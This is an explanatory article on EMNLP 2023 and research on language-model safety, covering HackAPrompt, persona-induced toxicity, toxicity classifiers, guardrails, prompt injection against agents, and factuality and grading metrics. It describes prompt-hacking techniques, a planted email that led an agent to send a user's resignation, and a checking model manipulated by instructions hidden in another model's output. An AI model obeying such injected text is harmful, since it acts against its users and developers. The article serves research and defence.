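# EMNLP 2023 in Singapore and its research on language model safety and alignment

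## The conference and the place of safety in its programme

EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, is a yearly research meeting on software that works with human language, including tasks such as machine translation, summarisation and question answering. SIGDAT, a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs the conference. The 2023 meeting took place in Singapore and online from 6 to 10 December, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

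ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that is trained to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Such a model can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers call this in-context learning. A program that will attempt almost anything a user types is useful, but its behaviour is hard to guarantee. Alignment research aims to make a model behave as its developers, its users or society intend. Safety is a looser term that covers accidents, misuse and the harm a model's output can do to people.

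The general chair, Yuji Matsumoto of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, wrote in his welcome message to the proceedings, *The 2023 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2023), that it is "difficult to guarantee that Large Language Models produce honest and harmless outputs". He added that public access to the models had begun to give people "a feeling of fear", and that nobody knew precisely why or how in-context learning works. The rest of the message covered the hybrid format, the committees, the sponsors and the rental of Universal Studios Singapore for the social event.

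EMNLP's call for papers set 23 June 2023 as the deadline for direct submissions, less than seven months after ChatGPT appeared. The programme's papers on chatbots of this kind therefore report what researchers did in the first half-year of public use.

### How a paper got in

The programme chairs, Houda Bouamor, Juan Pino and Kalika Bali, received 4,909 submissions, 719 more than the year before and a record for the conference. They rejected 256 without review, many for lacking the required section on limitations. They accepted 1,047 papers, or 21.3%, to the main conference and another 1,060 to Findings, a companion volume for papers judged sound but not chosen for the main conference. In total, 42.9% of submissions were accepted. The chairs kept the main conference about as selective as in earlier years and enlarged Findings to be more inclusive. The same reviewers assessed both groups,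 so Findings papers are also peer-reviewed.

With journal papers included, the main programme had 1,105 presentations, made up of 234 talks and 871 posters. The chairs tried to assign formats by the authors' interest and the nature of the work, so a poster was not meant to mark a weaker paper. Industry papers (77) and software demonstrations (52) had separate tracks. Workshops are smaller meetings on a single subject, with their own organisers and calls for papers.

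The chairs divided main conference submissions among 27 tracks, or subject areas, each led by senior researchers. One was the theme track, which covered the conference's special topic for the year, "Large Language Models and the Future of NLP". It drew over 200 submissions, making it one of the five most popular tracks.

Reviewers also had to state whether a submission raised an ethical concern, and they flagged 54, or roughly one in 90. The two ethics chairs, Kemal Oflazer and Francisco Guzman, went through these and sent 23 for a full review, in which two members of a 42-person ethics committee assessed each paper. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that met the same month, the rate was about one in 26, with 502 papers flagged among 13,300 submissions (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). Different subjects and different rules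 for flagging could explain the gap, and neither figure measures how risky the research was. Ethics review checks individual studies, so a conference can do it thoroughly and still have little research on whether models are safe.

### Where safety appeared and where it did not

None of the 27 topics in EMNLP 2023's call for papers had safety or alignment in its name. The list did include "Ethics in NLP" and "Interpretability, Interactivity and Analysis of Models for NLP". Someone submitting a paper on getting a chatbot to ignore its instructions had to choose the nearest topic, which might be ethics, dialogue, the analysis of language models or the theme track.

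Safety research still appeared in the programme under other names. In the main conference proceedings, Yifan Li and colleagues evaluated object hallucination, where a model that takes both images and text describes things that are not in the picture. Xuanli He and colleagues wrote on defences against backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a chosen trigger later makes the model misbehave. Jihyung Moon and colleagues analysed norm violations in live-stream chat, a topic close to work on toxicity classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be abusive or hateful. Pengyu Wang and colleagues built a detector for sentences written by AI. The paper most clearly linked to misuse was *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, for which Schulhoff and colleagues (2023) collected more than 600,000 hostile prompts through a public competition. Its subject is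 prompt hacking, which means writing input that makes a model ignore its instructions and covers both prompt injection and jailbreaking.

The workshops followed the same pattern. EMNLP announced 20 workshops and co-located events for 6 and 7 December, and none had safety or alignment in its title. BlackboxNLP, then in its sixth edition, was the closest in method. It covers the analysis and interpretation of neural networks, often using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they carry. GenBench, a new workshop, dealt with generalisation, roughly whether a system still works on material unlike its training data. GEM was about evaluating generated text. Anyone claiming that a model is safe needs methods like these, but the organisers had not set up these workshops for that purpose. Several other events were about particular languages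 or mixing them, including the first Arabic NLP conference and the first workshop on Bangla.

The plenary sessions were not about safety either. Jong Park of KAIST, a South Korean university, spoke on NLP for people with particular needs, such as children and deaf people. He ended his abstract with the worry that large language models might harm diversity. Emily Mower Provost of the University of Michigan spoke on tracking mental health through speech. Christopher Manning of Stanford University gave an optimistic talk on academic research. One of his two examples was a new way to train models on human preferences, an alternative to the usual algorithm in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on people's choices between outputs, so that it can score how well new outputs match those preferences. They then train the language model to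 produce outputs that score well. The plenary panel, on inclusive communication, included a conference interpreter, a researcher on accessibility for deaf people and an engineer who had built a glove that recognises sign language.

EMNLP gave best paper awards for long, short, theme, industry and demonstration papers, and outstanding paper awards within each track. A committee of 26 chose the winners from 107 candidates. Safety had no track, so it had no award of its own. The best long paper studied what happens inside a model. EMNLP (2023) announced the winners on its website on 10 December, the last day of the meeting.

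### What counts of the literature show

Safety had no heading in the programme, so it is hard to tell from the programme how much safety research there was without counting papers. The broadest count that includes EMNLP is by Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap!*. They gathered 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues: four for machine learning and AI in general, five for NLP (including EMNLP) and three for ethics or security. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept any paper with at least one match. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each title and abstract and remove papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442.

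The total rose from 510 in 2020 to 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 figure of 1,275 is incomplete because two of the largest conferences were not yet in the databases. The total grew by about 26% in 2023, the year of the Singapore meeting, and by 58% in 2024. Some of that growth reflects a rise in papers of every kind, since submissions to EMNLP itself grew by 17% between 2022 and 2023.

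The share of papers about safety is a better guide than the total number, and is available for three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In a 2026 count, which used a language model to classify accepted papers from their titles and abstracts, safety papers made up 1.0% of the total in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. This count put fairness and truthfulness in separate categories, so its definition of safety is narrower than Roytburg and Miller's. Even so, both counts have their steepest early rise after 2023, shortly after EMNLP met in Singapore.

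Neither count gives a share for EMNLP 2023. Roytburg and Miller took their NLP papers from the ACL Anthology, the online archive that holds EMNLP's proceedings, and 2,156 of the 52,604 papers (4.1%) passed both filters. That pool covers five venues and six years, includes workshop papers, and has no separate figure for EMNLP.

The filters also missed some relevant papers. In an appendix to the preprint, *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller describe a test on 225 papers with known labels, a third of them on safety, a third on ethics and a third on neither. The keyword search found 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. Its false positive rates were high, at 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, as might be expected with words like "testing", "validation" and "transparency" on the lists. The language model was used to remove these false matches, and it agreed with two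 human annotators on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions, but it could not recover papers that the keywords had missed. The real miss rate is probably higher than the test suggests, because the labelled safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords.

The lists in the appendix include "prompt hacking", "hate speech" and "interpretability" but not "toxicity" or "hallucination", which are awkward gaps for an NLP conference. A paper on toxic output that used none of the listed words would be missed. (Each printed list has about 80 terms, fewer than the 114 and 102 that Roytburg and Miller report, so their search may have used some words that the appendix lacks.) Roytburg and Miller also told the language model to exclude papers on a dataset or survey unless these made a new contribution to ethics or safety. That rule could affect EMNLP more than most venues, because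 Resources and Evaluation was one of its busiest tracks in 2023 and building a dataset is a normal way to do safety research there, as the prompt hacking competition did.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They classed a paper as safety or ethics if its keywords all came from one list and as mixed if they came from both, and they labelled authors by the papers they had written. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

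That number probably overstates the divide. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, which makes their labels more alike whether or not they prefer to work with their own side. If the labels are applied strictly, someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers could never have a joint paper in the data, since it would have to belong to both classes. The calculation must have placed some mixed authors in one camp or the other, but the methods section contains no rule for doing so. Mixed authors are 51% of the network, so the rule could matter a good deal.

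The distances between researchers are also less stark. In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% if labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

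Some division of labour between safety and ethics research is plausible, though. Roytburg and Miller list prompt hacking and interpretability under safety, and hate speech, misinformation and content moderation under ethics. EMNLP published work on all of these topics in 2023 without having to choose between the two fields.

Another gap is in the languages studied. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications on LLM safety from 2020 to 2024, drawn from major NLP conferences and workshops in the ACL family. Most of the research was on English. Even other languages with plenty of data got very little attention, researchers seldom studied a language other than English on its own, and the gap between English and other languages grew over the period. The community prides itself on its linguistic range, and EMNLP had renamed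 one of its tracks "Multilinguality and Linguistic Diversity" for 2023 and hosted those events on Arabic, Bangla and code-switching, but little of this expertise went into safety. This matters in practice if a model that refuses a harmful request in English complies in another language. A later systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, warns that safety mechanisms may not carry over to other languages, and names a shortage of datasets and biased evaluations among the obstacles to finding out.

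### Safety in later calls for papers

Two years after the Singapore meeting, safety had a heading in EMNLP's list of topics. "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" came first in the list for the 2025 meeting in Suzhou, China. The 2023 list was alphabetical but the 2025 list was not, so the placement looks deliberate. But no topic in EMNLP's 2026 *Call for Main Conference Papers* has safety or alignment in its name.

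| Meeting | Topics closest to safety in the call for papers |
|---|---|
| 2023, Singapore | Ethics in NLP; Interpretability, Interactivity and Analysis of Models for NLP |
| 2025, Suzhou | Safety and Alignment in LLMs; Ethics, Bias, and Fairness; Interpretability, Model Editing, Transparency, and Explainability |
| 2026, Budapest | LLM Security; Ethics, Bias, and Fairness; Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP |

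The organisers gave no reason for the change in the call. "LLM Security" suits work on prompt hacking, where there is an attacker, better than work on models that mislead their users without being attacked. Researchers submitting the second kind of paper again had to choose the nearest heading, much as in 2023. Workshops, by contrast, had moved towards naming alignment explicitly. WiNLP, which was also among the 20 events in Singapore, listed safety and alignment in large language models as a topic for its 2026 edition. PANDORA, another workshop at the Budapest meeting, had "Responsible Alignment" in its full title. Its organisers wrote in their *Call for Papers* that disagreement among the people who rate a model's outputs is often a meaningful signal and not just noise.

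## The prompt hacking competition and tests of toxic output

HackAPrompt, the competition behind EMNLP's best theme paper, ran in May and June 2023. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed, alone or in teams of up to four, for $37,500 in prizes. OpenAI was one of the 13 sponsors. Earlier work on prompt hacking had relied on small case studies or at most a few thousand prompts, and Schulhoff and colleagues wanted enough data to measure how well attacks work.

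### How the competition worked

Each of the ten levels imitated an application built on a language model. The organisers wrote a template that gave the model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish or thinking up a film title, and left a gap where entrants could write whatever they liked. To beat a level, entrants had to make the model abandon its task and output exactly "I have been PWNED" (hacker slang for being beaten). In one level, they instead had to make it reveal a secret key hidden in the template.

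Some later levels added obstacles. One banned a list of words close to the target phrase, another put a backslash before every character the entrant typed, and the tenth accepted only emojis. Entrants could attack GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) or FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google.

To score a solved level, the organisers subtracted the prompt's length in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) from 100,000 and multiplied the result by the level's difficulty, from 1 to 10. They doubled the score for ChatGPT because it had been the hardest target in their own tests. Their worked example uses 10,000 instead of 100,000, so a 500-token prompt against ChatGPT at difficulty 3 earns 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. Those 500 tokens reduce the score by 5% when the formula uses 10,000, but by only 0.5% when it uses 100,000.

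The bonus for using ChatGPT added far more to a score than keeping the prompt short. ChatGPT tended to print the target phrase and then add more text, so the attempt did not count. One team found that a prompt thousands of tokens long left room for only a few words of reply, and leaderboard scores rose markedly.

### What the success rates mean

Entrants could practise in an online playground before submitting their best prompt for each level. Schulhoff and colleagues kept the two sets of data apart:

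| Data | Prompts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in the playground | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Submitted to the leaderboard | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

The gap arises mostly because people chose which prompts to submit. Someone stuck on a level might try hundreds of variations in the playground, each counted as a failure, and then submit the one that worked. Neither rate measures the chance that an attack will succeed against a typical chatbot. The playground rate depends on how long people persisted with the hard levels, and the submission rate depends on how carefully they tested their prompts first.

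Entrants beat nine of the ten levels within the first few days, although the organisers had followed the best practice of the time and thought their templates were robust. Nobody beat the emoji level, which may have no solution.

The three models had similar success rates in the playground: 8.5% for FlanT5-XXL, 7.4% for GPT-3 and 7.2% for ChatGPT. The paper labels these figures as submissions, but they add up to the playground totals. The similar rates are weak evidence that ChatGPT was no more secure than the others, because entrants chose which model to attack on which level, and the double score gave them a reason to persist with ChatGPT.

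Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the attacks into 29 techniques, drawing on earlier papers as well as the entries. Broadly, some techniques tell the model to disregard its instructions, some disguise words that a filter would catch, and others change the context so that the unwanted output seems to fit. To rank the techniques by frequency, the researchers had GPT-4 label 1,000 prompts. Its labels matched their own only about 75% of the time, so the ranking is rough. The paper's text and a figure caption also name different techniques as the second most common, after plain instructions. The researchers also counted words and found that "please" was significantly rarer in successful prompts.

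The harmless target phrase let a program check every output, and it kept the contest from producing dangerous text. The contest tested whether a user's text could override a developer's instructions. It barely tested the training that makes models refuse hateful or dangerous requests, because a model has no reason to refuse to print a harmless sentence. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that a model that will print an arbitrary phrase may also print toxic text, or a command that makes another program do damage. The argument is stronger for commands, because the attacker needs an exact string of characters. To get toxic text, the attacker still has to overcome the model's training to refuse.

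The exact-wording rule also excluded some partial successes. The winning team spent much of its time on the last hard level trying to remove a full stop that ChatGPT kept adding to the phrase.

The entrants were also self-selected. They often competed for money, and some spent days on trial and error, so the data are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would break a chatbot. This matters less for the main conclusion, that defences written into the prompt "do not work", because a defence has to stop determined attackers and one working attack is enough to defeat it.

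The individual prompts went out of date quickly. Schulhoff and colleagues re-ran a sample of successful ones on the original models and on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and found that they transferred unevenly to other models. Prompts that had worked on ChatGPT worked poorly even on a newer version of it, probably because OpenAI had been working on the problem.

The Findings paper *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring real harm. Its attacks got ChatGPT to reveal some personal contact details despite the model's safety training, though their overall success rate was not high.

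### ChatGPT with a persona

HackAPrompt's entrants worked against a developer's instructions, but those instructions can also make a model unsafe. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) studied the "system" setting in ChatGPT's programming interface, which developers use to shape the model's behaviour for a whole conversation. In March 2023 they used it to make gpt-3.5-turbo speak like each of 90 personas. Most were well-known figures, such as politicians, journalists and dictators. Twelve were common names from six countries, and nine were plain descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad person".

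The researchers asked each persona to comment on subjects including countries, religions, professions and genders. They also had it complete 2,000 unfinished sentences from an existing dataset. This gave about 500,000 outputs, which they scored from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. Because ChatGPT sometimes declined to answer, they measured separately how often it responded when asked outright for something toxic.

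| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Response rate to toxic requests | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |

The toxicity figures for comments are higher than a typical reply would score, because most of the analysis used requests for something bad about the subject, and Deshpande and colleagues reported the highest score among five outputs for each pairing of persona and subject. With a neutral request, the average across the study fell from 0.28 to 0.17, although more than 8% of those replies still scored above 0.5.

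The completed sentences are a useful check because the researchers took only one output for each and did not ask for anything negative. The dictator personas scored 0.16, not far above the 0.09 for ChatGPT without a persona. "A bad person" still scored 0.42, so that persona's effect is not just due to how the researchers asked.

With a line or two added in the system setting, ChatGPT went from refusing most toxic requests to answering nearly all of them. That change is more worrying than the toxic language itself, which is expected from a model told to talk like a bad person. A company building a product on the model controls the system setting, and its customers may never see it.

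Deshpande and colleagues also found that toxicity rose with how "bad" an earlier OpenAI model rated a persona, with a correlation of 0.7. The toxicity seems to have reflected ChatGPT's own bias for or against the people it imitated. It also differed between the groups that the personas talked about. The researchers suggested that biased human feedback in training might be the cause, but they did not test this.

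### Toxicity classifiers on real conversations

These scores depend on the accuracy of the classifier that produces them. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang et al., 2023) tested several classifiers on messages that people send to a chatbot. Its dataset has 10,166 messages from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model, collected over two weeks in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the messages and judged 7.1% of them toxic. That figure includes attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, which made up 1.75% of all messages.

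Of the widely used tools, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective API caught 2.7%. Most of the messages they flagged were toxic (84.3% and 90.9%, respectively). HateBERT, a research model, caught 77.3% of the toxic messages, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the difference between chatbots and social media, the source of most earlier training data. People on social media usually state their views directly, so a classifier can learn a lot from abusive wording. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A polite request for a hateful joke may contain no abusive language, because the toxic part is what the user wants the chatbot to write. A jailbreak is even harder to spot, since it may surround the request with harmless text.

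To test the explanation, the researchers trained copies of one small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic messages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Training on ToxicChat gave 72.1 out of 100. The best of six older datasets, ConvAbuse, gave 51.6, and all six combined gave 42.7, so adding more of the older data did not help. ConvAbuse consists of conversations with AI systems, so one would expect it to be the best of the older datasets if the setting matters.

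Some of ToxicChat's advantage may have come from its labels. The same four people labelled the training and test messages, so a model trained on ToxicChat learned their idea of toxicity, which may differ from Google's or OpenAI's. The sample is also narrow, since it comes from one demo, is almost entirely in English, and includes only the first message of each conversation.

To save labelling work, Lin and colleagues assumed that messages with a very low Perspective API score were harmless and left them out of the evaluation. Any toxic messages among them would have counted as further misses for Perspective, so the 2.7% figure is probably too high.

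Perspective may have missed less of the toxicity in the output of ChatGPT's personas, because the examples that Deshpande and colleagues printed are mostly open insults, which are much closer to social media posts. But Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found that models can also produce toxic text without overt abuse. Classifiers mostly miss such text, though retraining them on it helps.

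### Checks before and after the model answers

Developers who could not rely on the prompt or a standard classifier could add further checks around the model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, demonstrated an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA that sits between the user and the language model. Developers use Colang, a language that mixes English with Python, to write rules, or "rails", for what the system may discuss and how a conversation should go.

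Before the chatbot answers, the toolkit uses a language model to check whether the user's message would lead the chatbot to break its policies. Afterwards, it uses a language model to check whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. Developers can also have the toolkit compare an answer with a source document, or generate several answers to the same question and check that they are consistent, since made-up answers often differ each time.

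Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation checks on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. The older text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts on its own and 97% with both checks, but 5% of the helpful prompts were also blocked. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the checks raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 93% to about 99%, and 2% of the helpful ones were blocked. With only 100 harmful prompts in the test, the gain for gpt-3.5-turbo amounts to about six prompts.

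The harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so nobody had written them to get past these particular checks. HackAPrompt gives reason to expect that the checks would do worse against prompts written for that purpose. The checking model is also a language model and can be manipulated in the same way as the first. Schulhoff and colleagues describe attacks in which the first model's output contains an instruction that the checking model then follows.

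The toolkit's method of steering a conversation also takes three model calls in sequence, which roughly triples the cost and the waiting time. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety, and recommended using it with models that already had safety training.

### Prompt injection in 2025 and 2026

Participants in HackAPrompt typed their attacks directly into the models. By 2025, much of the concern was about agents, systems that read web pages and emails and then act for the user. An attacker can hide instructions in those pages and emails without interacting with the agent directly.

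In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. Current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" of this kind inside a prompt, he wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He warned that the flaw might never be fully fixed and advised organisations to limit the damage it can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

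OpenAI took a similar view of its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a language model to invent attacks on the agent, test them in a simulator and improve them. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI uses such attacks to retrain the agent, which should help against known attacks but does not guarantee protection against new ones.

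Three months later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks of this kind. A 2025 attack disguised as a routine work email succeeded half the time in testing. OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knew of failed because the agent refused, but gave no overall rate. For the rest, OpenAI tries to limit what a deceived agent can do, for example by asking the user before private information goes to a third party. Schulhoff and colleagues had also made the comparison with social engineering in 2023, writing that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain".

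Competitions now test agents as well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that collected 1.8 million prompt injection attacks in one month on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 of the attacks, about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for instance by giving unauthorised access to data or making illicit financial transactions. These actions are much closer to real harms than producing a harmless phrase. The difference between this rate and HackAPrompt's 7.7% does not show progress, because the tasks and attackers were different.

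Learn Prompting announced HackAPrompt's return in January 2025 in *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025), and the competition opened later that year with OpenAI as sponsor and more than $100,000 in prizes. Its targets were no longer limited to the harmless phrase. The opening track, according to Learn Prompting's newsletter, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and explosives, and a track on agents was due to follow in June. The organisers have since released all the submissions from the contest's "Pliny track", according to a copy of the HackAPrompt website.

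## Experiments on scoring outputs and training to preferences

A toxicity classifier gives a whole text one score. A single score works less well for factual accuracy, because a long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and that 40% of the sentences were partly right and partly wrong.

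### Checking facts one at a time

Min and colleagues split a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. They then check every fact against a chosen source and take the share that the source supports. For a text y:

f(y) = supported facts in y ÷ all facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y), the share of facts in a response that are supported, over the prompts it answers. Suppose a model writes two biographies. Two of the three facts in the first are supported, and one of the ten in the second. The biographies score 66.7% and 10%, so the model scores 38.3%. If it declines to write a third biography, its score stays the same. A method that required every fact to be supported would give both biographies zero.

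The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a draft list of the atomic facts in each biography, and a second group checked the facts against English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography.

| System | Prompts answered | Facts per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (an earlier OpenAI model) | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
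| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (uses a search engine) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Part of its shortfall comes from how the score treats irrelevant material. The freelancers could mark a fact as irrelevant to the person, and the published percentages add up only if those facts count as unsupported. If irrelevant facts were excluded, PerplexityAI would score about 85%, ChatGPT about 65% and InstructGPT about 49%. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the question. Its citations didn't indicate whether a sentence was accurate, since they accompanied 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

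Accuracy also depended on how well known the person was. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography, a pattern that a test with short answers would miss.

To avoid the cost of human checking, Min and colleagues built an automatic version. One language model splits the text into facts, a search tool finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another model labels each fact true or false. They report an error under 2 percentage points compared with the human-rated score, but no single version achieved that for all three systems tested. The version based on a small LLaMA model, with an extra check on word probabilities, was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. With ChatGPT as the checker, the errors were 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, respectively.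 Min and colleagues recommend running both versions, since someone testing a new model cannot know in advance which will suit it.

Errors also cancel out in the total when some true facts are marked false and some false facts are marked true. Labelling facts at random would have come within 7.5 points of the right score for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. The automatic score is therefore better for ranking models than for finding the false statement in an answer. On a larger set of 12 models and human-written biographies, scores from the two recommended versions had a correlation of 0.99.

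FActScore ignores omissions. Min and colleagues cite an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she got back into the line of succession. A model can raise its score by writing less or by declining hard questions, so they advise also reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts. Every fact has equal weight, so a wrong date lowers the score as much as a false criminal accusation. The source and the human labels can also be wrong. Of 30 PerplexityAI facts that the freelancers marked as unsupported, one resulted from an inconsistency in Wikipedia and three from the freelancers' mistakes.

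*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps. It also keeps the assumptions that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself.

### Language models as graders

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade summaries on qualities such as coherence, meaning how well organised a summary is. Their prompt describes the task, defines the quality and sets a scale, for example from 1 to 5. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps. It then receives those steps along with the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a score.

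Models often settle on the same digit for most texts and seldom use decimals, which produces many ties. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted each possible score by the probability that the model would give it:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If the model would give a summary a score of 3 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.1, the summary gets the weighted average, 3.2. GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling 20 answers.

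On a benchmark of news summaries, G-Eval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.) The best earlier method, UniEval, reached 0.474, and ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, reached 0.165. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4 itself. It reached 0.479 when simply asked for a score from 1 to 5, while GPT-3.5 reached only 0.401 with the full G-Eval method. In the Findings paper *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings brought them closer to human ones.

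Liu and colleagues also tested whether the grader favoured text written by models. They had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which human judges had already compared. GPT-3.5's summaries got the higher average score even where the judges had preferred the human ones.

This is weak evidence on its own, because the averages were all between about 3.75 and 4 and the judges had agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Liu and colleagues called the study preliminary. They suggested as one possible explanation that a model may apply the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it grades. If so, they warned, using such grades as a training reward could fit a model to its own criteria rather than its readers'.

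Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. They instead tested models on the research group Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch expects of human work. This takes more effort than most standard benchmarks. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) later reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met the standard for employees.

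### Steering a model while it writes

RLHF uses scores to change a model's behaviour. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on good example answers. They then fit the reward model, r, so that the probability of someone choosing answer A over answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's reward is 2 higher, it is about 88%. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data.

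This training is expensive, and developers have to repeat it for each new model. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, left the language model's weights alone and applied a reward model during writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score. Deng and Raffel's method takes the k highest-scoring tokens and has the reward model rate the text as it would read with each of them added. It then picks the next token at random with probabilities

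softmax(z + βρ)

where z is the list of raw scores, ρ is the list of rewards (each from 0 to 1) and β sets the strength of the steering. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. The effect is to multiply each token's probability by e^(βρ) and then rescale. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With β at 10, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. With β at 100, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

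The reward model was a version of GPT-2 Small trained on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. It reuses its earlier calculations, so it only processes the candidate tokens at each step. In the main test, GPT-2 Large continued each prompt 25 times, and a prompt counted as toxic if Perspective API scored any continuation above 0.5. Deng and Raffel then repeated the test on LLaMA models. The results below are for k = 20. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, so a higher figure suggests less fluent writing.

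| Model and setting | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, β = 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, β = 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, β = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| LLaMA 65B, no steering | 21.5% | 10.4 |
| LLaMA 65B, β = 100 | 8.1% | 12.3 |
| LLaMA 65B, β = 500 | 1.9% | 28.6 |

Quark, the strongest of the retraining methods compared, produced toxic text for 3.5% of prompts, at a perplexity of 12.5. Reward-Augmented Decoding did about as well with β at 30, producing toxic text for 2.6% of prompts at a perplexity of 12.7. The comparison is approximate because Deng and Raffel used the Quark developers' older figures, and Perspective had changed since those were measured.

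The method was less effective on LLaMA, possibly because LLaMA divides text into tokens differently from the reward model. But steering added only about 3% to the computation needed to run LLaMA 65B, whereas GPT-2 Large needed 3.4 times as much computation with steering as without it.

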